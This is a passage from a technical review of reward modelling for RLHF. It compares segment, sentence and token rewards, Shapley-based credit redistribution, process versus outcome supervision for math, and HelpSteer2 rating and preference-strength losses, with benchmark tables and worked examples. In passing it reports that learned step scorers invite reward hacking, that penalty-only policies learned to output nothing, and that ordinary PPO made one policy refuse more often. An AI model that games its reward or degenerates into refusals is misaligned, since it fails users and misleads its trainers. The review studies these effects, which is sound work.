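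| Reward for Phi-3-mini | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 |
| Holistic | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 |
| Entropy segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Segment model, one reward at the end | 27.15 | 28.20 | 2,079 | 30.9 |
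| Holistic model, applied to each segment | 14.39 | 6.46 | 691 | 11.1 |

Segment rewards beat holistic rewards by 4.0 points with length controlled, and by 6.8 and 3.9 points on two other starting models, Phi-3.1-mini and Llama-3-8B. They beat token rewards by 3.2, 3.7 and 1.3 points on the three models, in the same order. With 805 prompts, the sampling error on such a gap is around 2 points, so the 1.3-point lead on Llama is weak evidence. There is also no measure of variation between training runs. The lead over holistic rewards is more convincing because it appears on all three models.

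Sentence rewards show how length can distort win rates. Their raw win rate is almost 4 points higher than that of holistic rewards, but their length-controlled win rate is 1.5 points lower. The "sentences" in this comparison also end at commas and colons, so they are actually clauses.

The general tests are scored without a judge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model scored 81.6%. Holistic training lowered this to 77.8%, while sentence, token and segment rewards raised it to 84.1%, 87.3% and 86.7%. Scores on the other general tests changed little, though the segment policy lost about 2 points on ARC, a set of science questions.

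The sixth row of the table comes close to the comparison missing from the 2023 experiment with human error labels. It uses the same segment reward model but gives a single reward at the last token, and most of the gain disappears. This suggests that spreading the reward out matters. However, the total reward also differs between the two versions, because the single reward is the average of the segment scores, while the spread-out version adds up normalised scores.

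The details of normalisation and placement turn out to be as important as the choice of segment:

| Change to the segment method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.05 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| No normalisation | 19.64 | 2,446 | 29.9 |
| One mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.34 | 2,420 | 31.3 |
| Mean and standard deviation of final segments | 20.30 | 2,551 | 29.2 |
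| Whole segment reward on its last token | 25.98 | 2,666 | 39.1 |
| Whole segment reward repeated on every token | 26.34 | 1,795 | 23.0 |

Without position-based normalisation, segment rewards do worse than holistic ones, so anyone who switches to a segment reward model but keeps the usual normalisation could easily conclude that dense rewards don't work. The model in the fifth row has a high Arena-Hard score but also the longest answers, and the Arena-Hard figures are not corrected for length.

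### Sentence rewards as differences

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li et al., 2025) scores each sentence by how much it changes a running score. If r(c₁…cᵢ) is the model's output after sentence i, the reward for that sentence is r(c₁…cᵢ) − r(c₁…cᵢ₋₁). The 2023 toxicity experiment calculated rewards the same way, but took the running score from a ready-made classifier. Here the model has to learn the running score from whole-answer preferences. Adding up the sentence rewards with equal weight doesn't work, because the intermediate scores cancel, as they did in the toxicity experiment, and the model is holistic again.

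Unequal weights prevent the cancellation. The reward model computes a vector for the full answer and one for the text up to each sentence. It takes the dot product of the full-answer vector with each of the others, then applies a softmax to get the weights, which are adjusted during training. The answer's score is the weighted sum of the sentence differences. With learned weights, the sentence scores affect how well the model fits the preferences, but the correct way to divide the total among sentences is still undetermined, since many combinations of weights and differences give the same total.

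On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, the sentence model chose the preferred answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a holistic model and 76.4% for a token model trained on the same data with the same settings. Most of the gain over the holistic model came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.9%. A version that averaged the differences without learned weights scored 78.0%, the same as the holistic model, as expected from the algebra.

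The policy results are weaker. DeepSeek-V3 compared answers to the AlpacaEval prompts from two 3-billion-parameter Llama policies, one trained with sentence rewards and the other with holistic rewards. The sentence-reward policy won 58.5% of comparisons, but only 51.4% after controlling for length, which is too close to 50% to count as a win on 805 prompts. Most of the raw lead probably came from longer answers.

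Qiu and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of reward placement by training one policy with the weighted sentence rewards and another with their sum at the last token, so that both received the same total reward. The policy given sentence-level rewards won 55.8% of comparisons, or 53.4% after controlling for length, which suggests a small but real benefit.

Good sentence boundaries also mattered. The researchers used a trained segmentation model because full stops also occur in decimals and code. Replacing its three-layer version with a one-layer version reduced the policy's win rate against the standard system to 39%. A nine-layer version gained almost nothing and made training take about 20% longer.

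### Cutting where the reward changes

Both methods fix the segment boundaries before estimating the rewards, whereas *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) scores every token first and starts a new segment where the reward changes sharply. To avoid cutting at every small fluctuation, it treats a token as good or bad only if its reward is above or below a baseline by some margin. Training then ignores segments whose sign is opposite to that of the whole answer, so a correct date in a bad answer is not penalised, but a wrong name in a good answer is not corrected either.

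Li and colleagues describe the choice of segment size with an error formula:

error = Σ_k Σ_(t in segment k) (r_t − r_k)² + c²K

Here r_t is the true reward of token t, r_k is the reward given to its segment, K is the number of segments, and c² is the noise in each reward. The first term falls as segments get smaller, and the second rises. For example, suppose four tokens have true rewards of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and c² is 0.5. One segment with an average reward of 0 has an error of 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, four single-token segments have an error of 0 + 2 = 2, and two segments, cut in the middle, have an error of 0 + 1 = 1. The formula shows why an intermediate size might be best, but it assumes the same noise for a token as for a long segment, and nobody observes the true token rewards.

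With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the method raised the average score on twelve benchmarks by 0.8 points for DPO, 1.2 for PPO and 1.9 for rejection sampling, which trains on the best of several sampled answers. Win rates judged by three annotators and GPT-4 rose by about 10% on 1,000 test prompts. However, the reward model learned from sentence-level quality scores and step-by-step labels for mathematics as well as preferences, so these gains are weak evidence of what whole-answer comparisons can achieve on their own.

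### Learning to rewrite the losing answer

Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, extract more information from each comparison by using the text of the winning answer. They train a language model to rewrite the losing answer as the winning one and to copy the winning answer unchanged. They score a new answer by comparing it with the model's output token by token. Each token before the first difference gets +1. From there on, a token gets −1 if the model would have written a different token at that position and 0 if it would have written the same one.

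Taking token scores from a target text avoids the problem of splitting a total score, but a good paraphrase loses points for not matching that text. Policies trained only on the penalties often learned to write nothing (68.5% of cases for Gemma-2B and 86% for Llama2-7B).

Zhou and colleagues compared token rewards with the same rewards summed and given at the end of the answer. On dialogue summaries with Gemma-2B, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to its starting model 61% of the time after ordinary PPO, 80% with the summed reward and 83% with token rewards. Most of the gain over ordinary PPO came from the new reward model, and little came from giving the reward token by token. On safety prompts the figures were 59%, 71% and 88%, so giving the reward token by token accounted for more than half of the gain. The policy trained with token rewards kept most of its helpfulness, while the one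 trained with ordinary PPO came to refuse more often.

GPT-4 wrote the preference labels for the dialogue task and also judged the results, so the labels and judgments could share a bias. Length probably doesn't explain the gain in this task, because the token-reward answers were about as long as the starting model's (149 against 147), while ordinary PPO's answers were longer (162). The ± figures beside the win rates nearly all equal p × (1 − p), where p is the win rate, so they don't measure how much results varied between runs.

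### Redistributing a finished score

Developers who already have a strong holistic reward model can keep it and divide its score among the parts of an answer. Chan and colleagues (2024) did this using the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each token. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *S2T-RLHF* that these weights may not reflect what caused the score.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, measure a segment's causal effect on the score more directly. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the score from adding that segment, over every order in which the segments could be added. SCAR, a method by Cao and colleagues, applies Shapley values to the parts of an answer.

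For example, an answer may contain a correct date and the wrong astronaut's name. The reward model might give 0 to an empty answer, 0.8 to the date alone, −0.2 to the name alone and 0.4 to both. The date then adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.7. The name adds −0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 if it comes second, so its value is −0.3. The two values add up to 0.4, the score of the whole answer.

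The exact calculation requires a score for every subset of segments. That is 4 subsets for two segments, about 1,000 for ten and about a million for twenty, so practical systems have to sample or group the segments. It also requires the reward model to score fragments, which can go badly wrong when training covered only complete answers. Three experiments point the same way:

- Yin and colleagues used a holistic model to reward each segment, and the policy ended up below its starting point, with answers less than half as long.
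- Qiu and colleagues' sentence-reward policy beat one trained on differences between a holistic model's partial scores in 76.5% of comparisons, or 59.5% with length controlled.
- Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, tested RED, which assigns each token the change in a holistic score. RED reached a 13.2% win rate on AlpacaEval, against 37.4% for plain GRPO.

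S2T-RLHF replaces one sentence at a time and rescores the complete answer, which avoids scoring fragments. It uses the changes in score to estimate how each sentence influences the reward, then applies a bargaining formula to give each sentence a share of the total reward. A small network divides each share among the sentence's tokens. This method requires extra reward-model calls for every sentence.

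Chen and colleagues argue against making rewards as fine as possible, because splitting noisy whole-answer preferences into token rewards can amplify the noise. They report more stable training, but they claim only competitive preference alignment, not higher quality. Their formula is limited because every share is positive. In an answer with a total of 0.4, the wrong name can receive less reward than the date but never a penalty.

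### Why the total matters

As in the toxicity experiment, dividing an answer's score into shares leaves the best policy unchanged if the shares add up to the original score, or to that score plus a number that depends only on the prompt. This assumes the same KL penalty and no discounting of later rewards. Shapley values, differences between successive partial scores and normalised attention weights all meet the sum condition. Repeating a segment's reward on every token does not, because the reward for a 20-token segment is then counted twenty times. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, this repetition made answers shorter and lowered every score.

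Training may not find the best policy, even when redistributing the reward leaves that policy unchanged. A segment's total reward is the same whether it is placed on the last token or divided evenly among the tokens, but the resulting policies differed by 5 points in length-controlled win rate and by about 400 characters per answer.

Shares that depend on later text cause a further problem, because PPO credits a token only with rewards from its own position onward. Suppose the correct name would raise the whole answer's score from 0.4 to 1.2, and that the correct name alone scores 0.3. The Shapley values become 0.85 for the date and 0.35 for the name. Correcting the name improves the answer by 0.8, but the name's own reward rises by only 0.65, from −0.3 to 0.35. The other 0.15 goes to the date, which comes before the name, so PPO doesn't credit the name with it. Differences between partial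 scores avoid this, since the score after the date doesn't depend on what follows, but they require a reward model that can judge unfinished text.

### Weighting tokens by reward-model gradients

Hu and colleagues keep the reward unchanged but adjust how strongly GRPO updates each token. They backpropagate through the reward model to find how small changes to its input would change the score, then convert this into a gradient with respect to the policy's token probabilities. This gives each token a number d_t, which is positive if making the token more likely should raise the score. The method requires the policy and reward model to use the same tokenizer.

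The method multiplies GRPO's shared advantage, A, by a separate weight for each token:

w_t = T × softmax_t(A × d_t / τ)

T is the number of tokens, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. Suppose a below-average answer has A = −1 and three tokens: part of the correct date (d = 0.5), a comma (d = 0) and the wrong name (d = −0.5). With τ = 1, the weights are 0.56, 0.92 and 1.52. Training suppresses the name almost three times as strongly as the date, but it still suppresses the date because the weights never change the sign of the advantage. The weights always average 1, which keeps the overall size of the advantage. This isn't the same as preserving the total reward, so it doesn't guarantee the same best policy.

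On Qwen3-14B-Base, the raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37.4% with GRPO to 49.6%, and Arena-Hard rose from 28.5% to 39.3%. The instruction-tuned version of the same model gained only 0.9 and 1.3 points, each within one standard deviation over three runs. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each answer reduced the AlpacaEval result to 32.6%, below plain GRPO. This shows that the gain depends on which tokens get the large weights, not merely on the weights being uneven.

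### Choosing the size of a segment

The table below shows results from the studies that control for length. Gains are relative to holistic rewards, and where a row has three figures, they are for Phi-3-mini, Phi-3.1-mini and Llama-3-8B.

| Unit | Noise | Extra work | Length-controlled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Highest | No segmentation | +0.8, +3.1 and +2.6 points (Yin and colleagues) |
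| Sentence or clause | Lower, but mixes good and bad content | Punctuation rules or a small segmentation model | −1.5 points on Phi-3-mini (Yin and colleagues); 51.4% of direct comparisons (Qiu and colleagues) |
| Entropy segment | Between the two | A language-model pass over each answer | +4.0, +6.8 and +3.9 points (Yin and colleagues) |

The main argument against token rewards is that they are noisy. Li and colleagues report that token rewards vary 10 to 100 times as much as whole-answer rewards. In Yin and colleagues' examples, a token model gave high scores to fragments of words and to parts of repeated sentences, while the segment model scored the repetitions low. Still, token rewards beat whole-answer rewards on all three models when length was controlled.

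Two of these studies compare methods most fairly on compute and tuning. Yin and colleagues used the same code and nearly identical settings for token, segment and holistic rewards, switching between them by changing the entropy cutoff. Hu and colleagues gave GRPO and their own method the same starting model, number of sampled answers and optimisation settings, and their method used 6–9% more GPU time. Qiu and colleagues matched the data and settings of their reward models. Zhou and colleagues used a shared code base, but their reward model generates text, so it takes more compute to run than one that returns a number.

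Length remains a concern when studies report judgements without correcting for it, as Hu and colleagues do with AlpacaEval and Li and colleagues do with GPT-4 and human judges. However, in the one training run whose lengths Hu and colleagues plot, their method ended with shorter answers than GRPO (498 tokens against 605).

Phrase-length segments are the best-supported choice so far for a developer who has only whole-answer preferences, provided the normalisation accounts for position. The evidence comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, trained with PPO on general instructions.

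## Scoring the steps of a solution

Preferences between whole answers don't determine how to divide a score among an answer's segments. Mathematical solutions offer more information for this, since their segments are reasoning steps, most of which are either right or wrong, and a program can often check the final answer. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score, normally by predicting whether the answer is correct. Process supervision means labeling the steps and outcome supervision means labeling the result, but developers can train a process reward model from either kind of label.

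### Two ways to label a step

Suppose the task is to find the numerator x of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. A solution starts correctly with x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, but its second line is 5x = 6x − 7, where the 7 should have been doubled. The correct line is 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. A person who knows algebra can mark that second line as wrong.

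The other method needs only the correct final answer. The policy completes the solution eight times starting just before the step and eight times starting just after it. Suppose 6 of the first 8 continuations reach the correct answer, 14, but only 2 of the second 8 do, by going back and correcting the error. The estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step scores −0.5.

This score is an advantage, estimated by sampling instead of by PPO's value model. The step scores add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the chance of success at the start, so they leave the best policy unchanged, like the sentence rewards in the toxicity experiment. Rewarding the chance of success itself would be a mistake, because a step that only restates the problem at 0.75 would receive another 0.75 without improving that chance. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove more generally, in *Do We Need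 to Verify Step by Step?*, that the advantage function of any policy is a valid step reward, but that rewarding the value after each step can lead to a worse policy.

With eight continuations at each point, the estimate of −0.5 is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.22. Reducing that error to 0.08 takes 64 continuations at each point. Even with eight, a ten-step solution needs about 80 extra completions.

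The deeper problem is that the estimate depends on the model writing the continuations, and more sampling doesn't fix that. A strong model may repair the algebra every time, so the wrong step scores close to zero, while a weak model may fail after a correct but unusual step, which then gets a low score. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, note that some methods call a step good if a correct continuation exists. The line 5x = 6x − 7 is a good step by that rule, since two continuations reached 14.

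VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) replaces PPO's value model with continuations from the current policy, which it uses to estimate each step's value during training. It therefore needs no separate step scorer, and the only reward is still the final result. Kazemnejad and colleagues developed it because trained value models can fail badly on long solutions. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) cites the finding that these models converge to nearly constant predictions for early steps, the kind of failure that makes segment rewards useful.

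### Human step labels and best-of-N selection

The best-known evidence for process supervision comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). People labelled the steps of GPT-4-generated solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so the only information the step labels add to an accurate outcome label is the location of the first error in an incorrect solution.

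The process reward model predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.17, so one doubtful step is enough to make the score low. The product also favours short solutions. If every step is at 0.99, a 20-step solution scores 0.82 and a 50-step solution scores 0.61.

Lightman and colleagues tested the models by best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model writes N solutions, the reward model picks one, and a program checks the answer in the chosen solution. The process model's picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both the outcome model and majority voting at every N, and its lead grew with N. With N at 100, it scored 72.9% on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

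The outcome model learned from 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the process model had. The process model learned from human-labelled solutions, most of them chosen because they looked convincing but reached a wrong answer. The researchers estimated in later simulations that this kind of selection makes process labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

They therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large process model instead of human labellers. They trained three reward models on the same solutions. The first was trained on the large model's labels for each step, the second on its label for the whole solution, and the third on whether the final answer was correct. The model trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size, and the one trained on whole-solution labels performed better than the one trained on final-answer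 checks.

It is debatable which of the two outcome-trained models is the fairer baseline. Answer checking gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues think MATH exaggerates this problem and prefer the baseline trained on verdicts, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. The choice depends on the purpose. Comparing against the verdict baseline shows how much it helps to know where an error is, because the same judge supplies both kinds of label. A developer who has only an answer checker should compare against the answer-checking baseline, since the verdicts come from a model trained on human step labels.

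The study never trained a policy against either reward model, so its results are about choosing among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier compared the two kinds of supervision on easier, grade-school problems and found similar final performance.

### Is outcome supervision statistically harder?

Jia and colleagues argue that it is not, within limits. Their method takes solutions with only a total reward and fits step rewards whose sums match the totals by least squares. With high probability, the error in judging any policy by these fitted rewards is at most a constant times

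H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

H is the number of steps, N the number of solutions, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, δ the allowed chance of failure, and C a measure of coverage. The bound applies to a policy's average total reward and does not guarantee that any single step score is right, so it is compatible with the ambiguity in segment rewards learned from preferences. Under good coverage, different ways of splitting the total reward still rank policies in nearly the same way. The true reward function must also be among the candidates.

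The result depends heavily on the coverage condition. C is the largest ratio of how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes a particular step there to how often the policy that produced the data does. If the new policy does so 30% of the time and the old one 3%, C is at least 10. If the new policy ever does so and the old one never does, C is infinite.

A polynomial bound can also require a lot of data. At a fixed error, the requirement grows in proportion to H³, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000. This is an upper bound, and less data may be enough in practice. C can also grow with length. In text generation, the situation at each step is everything written so far, and only one path leads to it, so the probability ratios between the new and old policies multiply across steps. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to write each of 50 steps, C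 is about 9,100. Learning from true step rewards depends on the same coverage, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but the guarantee becomes weak for both.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the goal. A human label that marks bad reasoning behind a correct answer provides information that no amount of outcome data can supply. For a developer who wants valid reasoning as well as correct answers, this is the stronger argument for step labels.

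Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show a limit to the equivalence in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, which studies a learner that must gather its own data. They construct a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes a number of samples exponential in d, the dimension of the reward function, while learning from step rewards takes only about d². They also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when coverage is good, and show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely. Ordinary RLHF also keeps those two stages separate, but it does not explore in the way the theory assumes.

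Emadi claims an exponential separation in the number of steps, arguing that each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, so evidence about an early step shrinks by a constant factor per step. In a manufacturing example with 10,000 outcomes and a factor of 0.85, the evidence runs out after about 47 steps, or 72 with a factor of 0.90. Sampling more solutions per problem helps only a little because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, they can be at most as informative as 10 independent samples. Emadi argues that the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply to this setting because coverage in it worsens exponentially with length.

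How easily an error can be detected then depends on how strong the blurring is. Suppose no later step can repair an error and each step is 99% reliable. After 100 more steps, a correct beginning still succeeds 37% of the time and an incorrect one never does, so the difference is easy to detect. Blurring is stronger when models often recover from errors or reach the right answer by luck. The preprint's assumptions are explicit, but a developer would have to measure how well they describe a given model.

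A second claim from 2026 has weaker support. Guo (2026) states in a University of Hong Kong doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, that training a verifier for n-step solutions takes about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. This assumes that two models can produce the same distribution of answers through different steps, which is plausible. The gap would not contradict Jia and colleagues, since it is smaller than a polynomial factor of n, but the proof doesn't establish it. The theorem's error bounds are proportional to n × ln(T/n)/T with step labels and n × ln(T)/T with outcome labels, where T is the number of examples. At n = 20 and T = 10,000, they differ by a factor of 1.5. The appendix derives a ratio of at least 1/log T, which does not establish a gap, and its sample counts favour outcome labels. Guo's experiment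 on MATH measured a ratio of 4.8, which is evidence for an advantage of step labels at one target error but not for the formula.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of simple binary generators, the number of examples needed does not grow with the length of the reasoning if the learner sees complete chains. This does not directly support process supervision, because the learner imitates those chains as demonstrations, whereas process supervision scores the policy's own steps.

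### Step labels from outcome-only training

Fan and colleagues show that a model can learn to find wrong steps without any step labels. Their method, TIPS, trains a language model to read a solution, reason about it, label each step and then predict whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole response, including the reasoning and the step labels. Checking the steps helps the model predict correctly, so training strengthens the checking.

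The test of step labels used ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or state that there is none. In the best-of-8 test, all scorers chose from the same eight solutions to each problem in five mathematics collections.

| Scorer | Labels | ProcessBench (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | None | 60.3 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 | 73.3 |
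| SCAN | Continuations | 61.7 | 69.2 |
| ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 | 68.8 |
| Majority vote | None | | 67.8 |

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, but it used an older base model and returned scores without reasoning, so the gap is weak evidence about human labels. SCAN and ImplicitPRM used the closely related Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training that model to write out its reasoning improved its step labelling by 13.9 points, compared with only 0.7 when it was trained to output labels directly.

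The 25-point gain in finding errors improved the choice of solutions by only half a point. A perfect chooser would have scored 78.1%, so there was room for more improvement. Better step labels may still help train a policy, but Fan and colleagues did not try this.

Their theoretical argument shows less than the experiment does. It establishes that if a verifier's verdicts are accurate and the steps determine the outcome, its reasoning must contain information about the steps. But it guarantees at most one bit per solution, because the outcome is either yes or no. Locating the first error among ten steps, or finding none, can take about 3.5 bits. The rest presumably comes from the model's existing skill. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weaker reasoner, verdicts kept improving while step labels got worse after an early peak. Developers therefore need some human-labelled steps for testing, even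 if they use none for training.

### What developers use

DeepSeek's researchers list process reward models among the unsuccessful attempts in their January 2025 report on R1. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels did not scale. They also warned that using a learned model to score steps can lead to reward hacking, and that retraining it complicates the system. They found such models useful for reranking answers and guiding search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit did not justify the extra computation. This is consistent with Lightman and colleagues' results, which all concerned reranking.

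R1 instead learned mathematics with GRPO and a reward for the final answer. Zhang (2026) writes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that giving every token the same credit is a crude approximation but works for shorter solutions. It evidently works for some long solutions too, since R1's solutions to a recent competition averaged about 23,000 tokens. The leading closed developers publish too little about their training for readers to tell whether they score steps.

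Research on credit assignment has moved towards agents, which act over many turns with tools. Of the 56 methods at the core of Zhang's survey, 31 concern agents wholly or partly and 21 concern reasoning alone. Continuations are harder to use with agents, because comparing two actions requires restarting from exactly the same state, and restoring the text of a conversation does not restore a changed file or web page. Zhang shows that without an exact restart, it may be impossible to tell from the data even whether an action helped or hurt.

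### From mathematics to open-ended answers

Sampling continuations can also be used for open-ended answers. A developer can complete an unfinished answer several times and average the holistic reward model's scores for the completions. This avoids the problem of scoring fragments, but every fault in the reward model's scoring affects the step values. A bias towards long answers, for example, would raise the value of any sentence that leads to a longer ending.

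Jia and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, under the same kind of coverage condition, but raters' preferences only roughly fit that model.

The experimental evidence is the part that applies least to ordinary answers. In mathematics, one false step can invalidate everything after it, so multiplying the steps' probabilities makes sense. An irrelevant clause makes a paragraph worse but leaves the rest useful, so a weighted sum suits it better. Some faults, such as omissions, can't be traced to a particular step. Fan and colleagues' method gained 2.5 to 5.4 points on agent tasks, far less than on mathematics, and they attribute this partly to failures caused by missing actions rather than visibly wrong ones. Missing information in an ordinary answer is hard to score for the same reason. Factual claims are the closest counterpart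 to mathematical steps, because each one can often be checked separately against a source.

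## Rating aspects of an answer and the strength of a preference

A label for a whole answer can cover faults that no single step or sentence contains, if it records more than which of two answers the annotator preferred. Annotators can rate several aspects of each answer, or report how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. Nvidia collected both kinds of label for the same answers, so the two kinds can be compared fairly.

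### Five ratings for each answer

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) released 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and most of the answers came from Nvidia's models. At least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five scales. The table gives the annotators' agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

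| Scale | What it covers | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | |
| Correctness | Accuracy and completeness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | Clarity and consistency | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | From simple to sophisticated | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | From brief to wordy | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

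Agreement rose partly because the researchers clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators. They also added two annotators whenever the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, kept the three ratings that agreed best, and dropped the prompt if those still differed by more than 2 points. In total, they discarded about half of all annotations. Keeping the ratings that agree raises kappa automatically, so the final figures for the cleaned data overstate how well people would agree on new answers.

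The reward model has a linear layer that maps the representation at the last token to five numbers instead of one. Training is a regression that minimises the mean squared difference between these numbers and the annotators' average ratings. Suppose the average ratings for the Apollo answer with the wrong astronaut are 1 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness, 3 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. If the model predicts 1.5, 2, 3, 1 and 2, the squared errors are 0.25, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the loss is their mean, 0.25. This loss reaches zero when the predictions match the ratings, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers widens.

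Wang and colleagues argue that ratings also help the model distinguish length from quality, because it has to predict verbosity as a separate number. This is plausible, but they don't compare length bias with and without the verbosity scale.

Some of the scales add little information. Correctness has a correlation of 0.943 with helpfulness, so it alone accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Coherence averages 3.64 out of 4, so it rarely distinguishes two answers. Complexity and verbosity are useful for controlling style but have little to do with which answer people find more helpful.

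### Comparing scores across prompts

Bradley-Terry scores can't be compared across prompts, because adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. Regression instead trains the model to match the annotators' ratings. If they gave an answer 3 and the model predicts 5, the loss rises, whatever score the other answer gets. A predicted 3 therefore means the same thing on every prompt, to the extent that annotators used the scale consistently. The loss doesn't guarantee that they did, and a 3 for a poem may not represent the same quality as a 3 for an answer to a tax question.

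A common scale across prompts is most useful for filtering data. A developer can discard every answer with a predicted helpfulness below 3, but can use Bradley-Terry scores only to choose among answers to the same prompt. The scale helps policy training less, because the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt cancels in GRPO, and PPO's value model can learn it from the prompt.

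### Two losses for preference strength

After rating the answers separately, the same annotators compared them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators could call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie. The guidelines reserved "slightly better" for small differences in clarity or formatting between answers that followed the instructions and were equally correct. If one answer was correct and the other wasn't, the annotator had to choose "much better". The strength therefore records information that a plain preference leaves out, such as whether the worse answer contained a serious error or was only less tidy.

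Let m be 1, 2 or 3 for these three strengths, let the gap be the winner's score minus the loser's, and let σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the function that turns a gap into a preference probability. The three losses are:

- Plain Bradley-Terry: −log σ(gap)
- Margin: −log σ(gap − m)
- Scaled: −m × log σ(gap)

Meta used the margin loss for Llama 2 in 2023, and Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss. The table shows both losses for the two Apollo answers, first with the gap of 0.8 from the earlier example and then with larger gaps in either direction.

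| Loss | Gap 0.8, strength 1 | Gap 0.8, strength 3 | Gap 3, strength 3 | Gap −3, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Margin | 0.80 | 2.31 | 0.69 | 6.00 |
| Scaled | 0.37 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 9.15 |

How hard training pushes the scores apart depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the gap. The slope of the margin loss never exceeds 1 in size. At a gap of 3 and strength 3, it is still 0.5, even though the model already gives the right answer a 95% chance of winning. The slope of the scaled loss there is only 0.14. If the model instead has the same pair badly wrong, with a gap of −3, the slopes are about 1.0 for the margin loss and 2.9 for the scaled loss. Compared with the margin loss, the scaled loss therefore focuses training more on serious mistakes and less on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

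The scaled loss also gives the same result as the plain loss on a dataset that contains each pair m times. It needs only relative weights, so it does not set how many points apart two scores should be. Wang and colleagues add that annotators make more errors when the difference between two answers is slight, and that the scaled loss gives those pairs the least weight.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

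Earlier comparisons between regression and Bradley-Terry models used different datasets, so it was unclear whether the method or the data caused the difference in results. Here both methods used the same prompts and answers, and annotators produced labels specifically for each method.

The researchers kept the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which these differed by more than 2 points. For example, a pair with preferences of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points. They then averaged and rounded the preferences for the remaining pairs, and removed another 22% because the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.878, again largely because the filter removes disagreement. Filtering did help the reward model, though.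 Keeping the pairs with a wide spread lowered the best model's score on RewardBench by 1.0 point, and using all annotations instead of the closest three lowered it by a further 0.4.

All the models in the next table started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The overall score is the average of the four category scores. In the "Hard chat" category, the model must choose between a good answer and a better one, or reject an appealing answer that misses the point.

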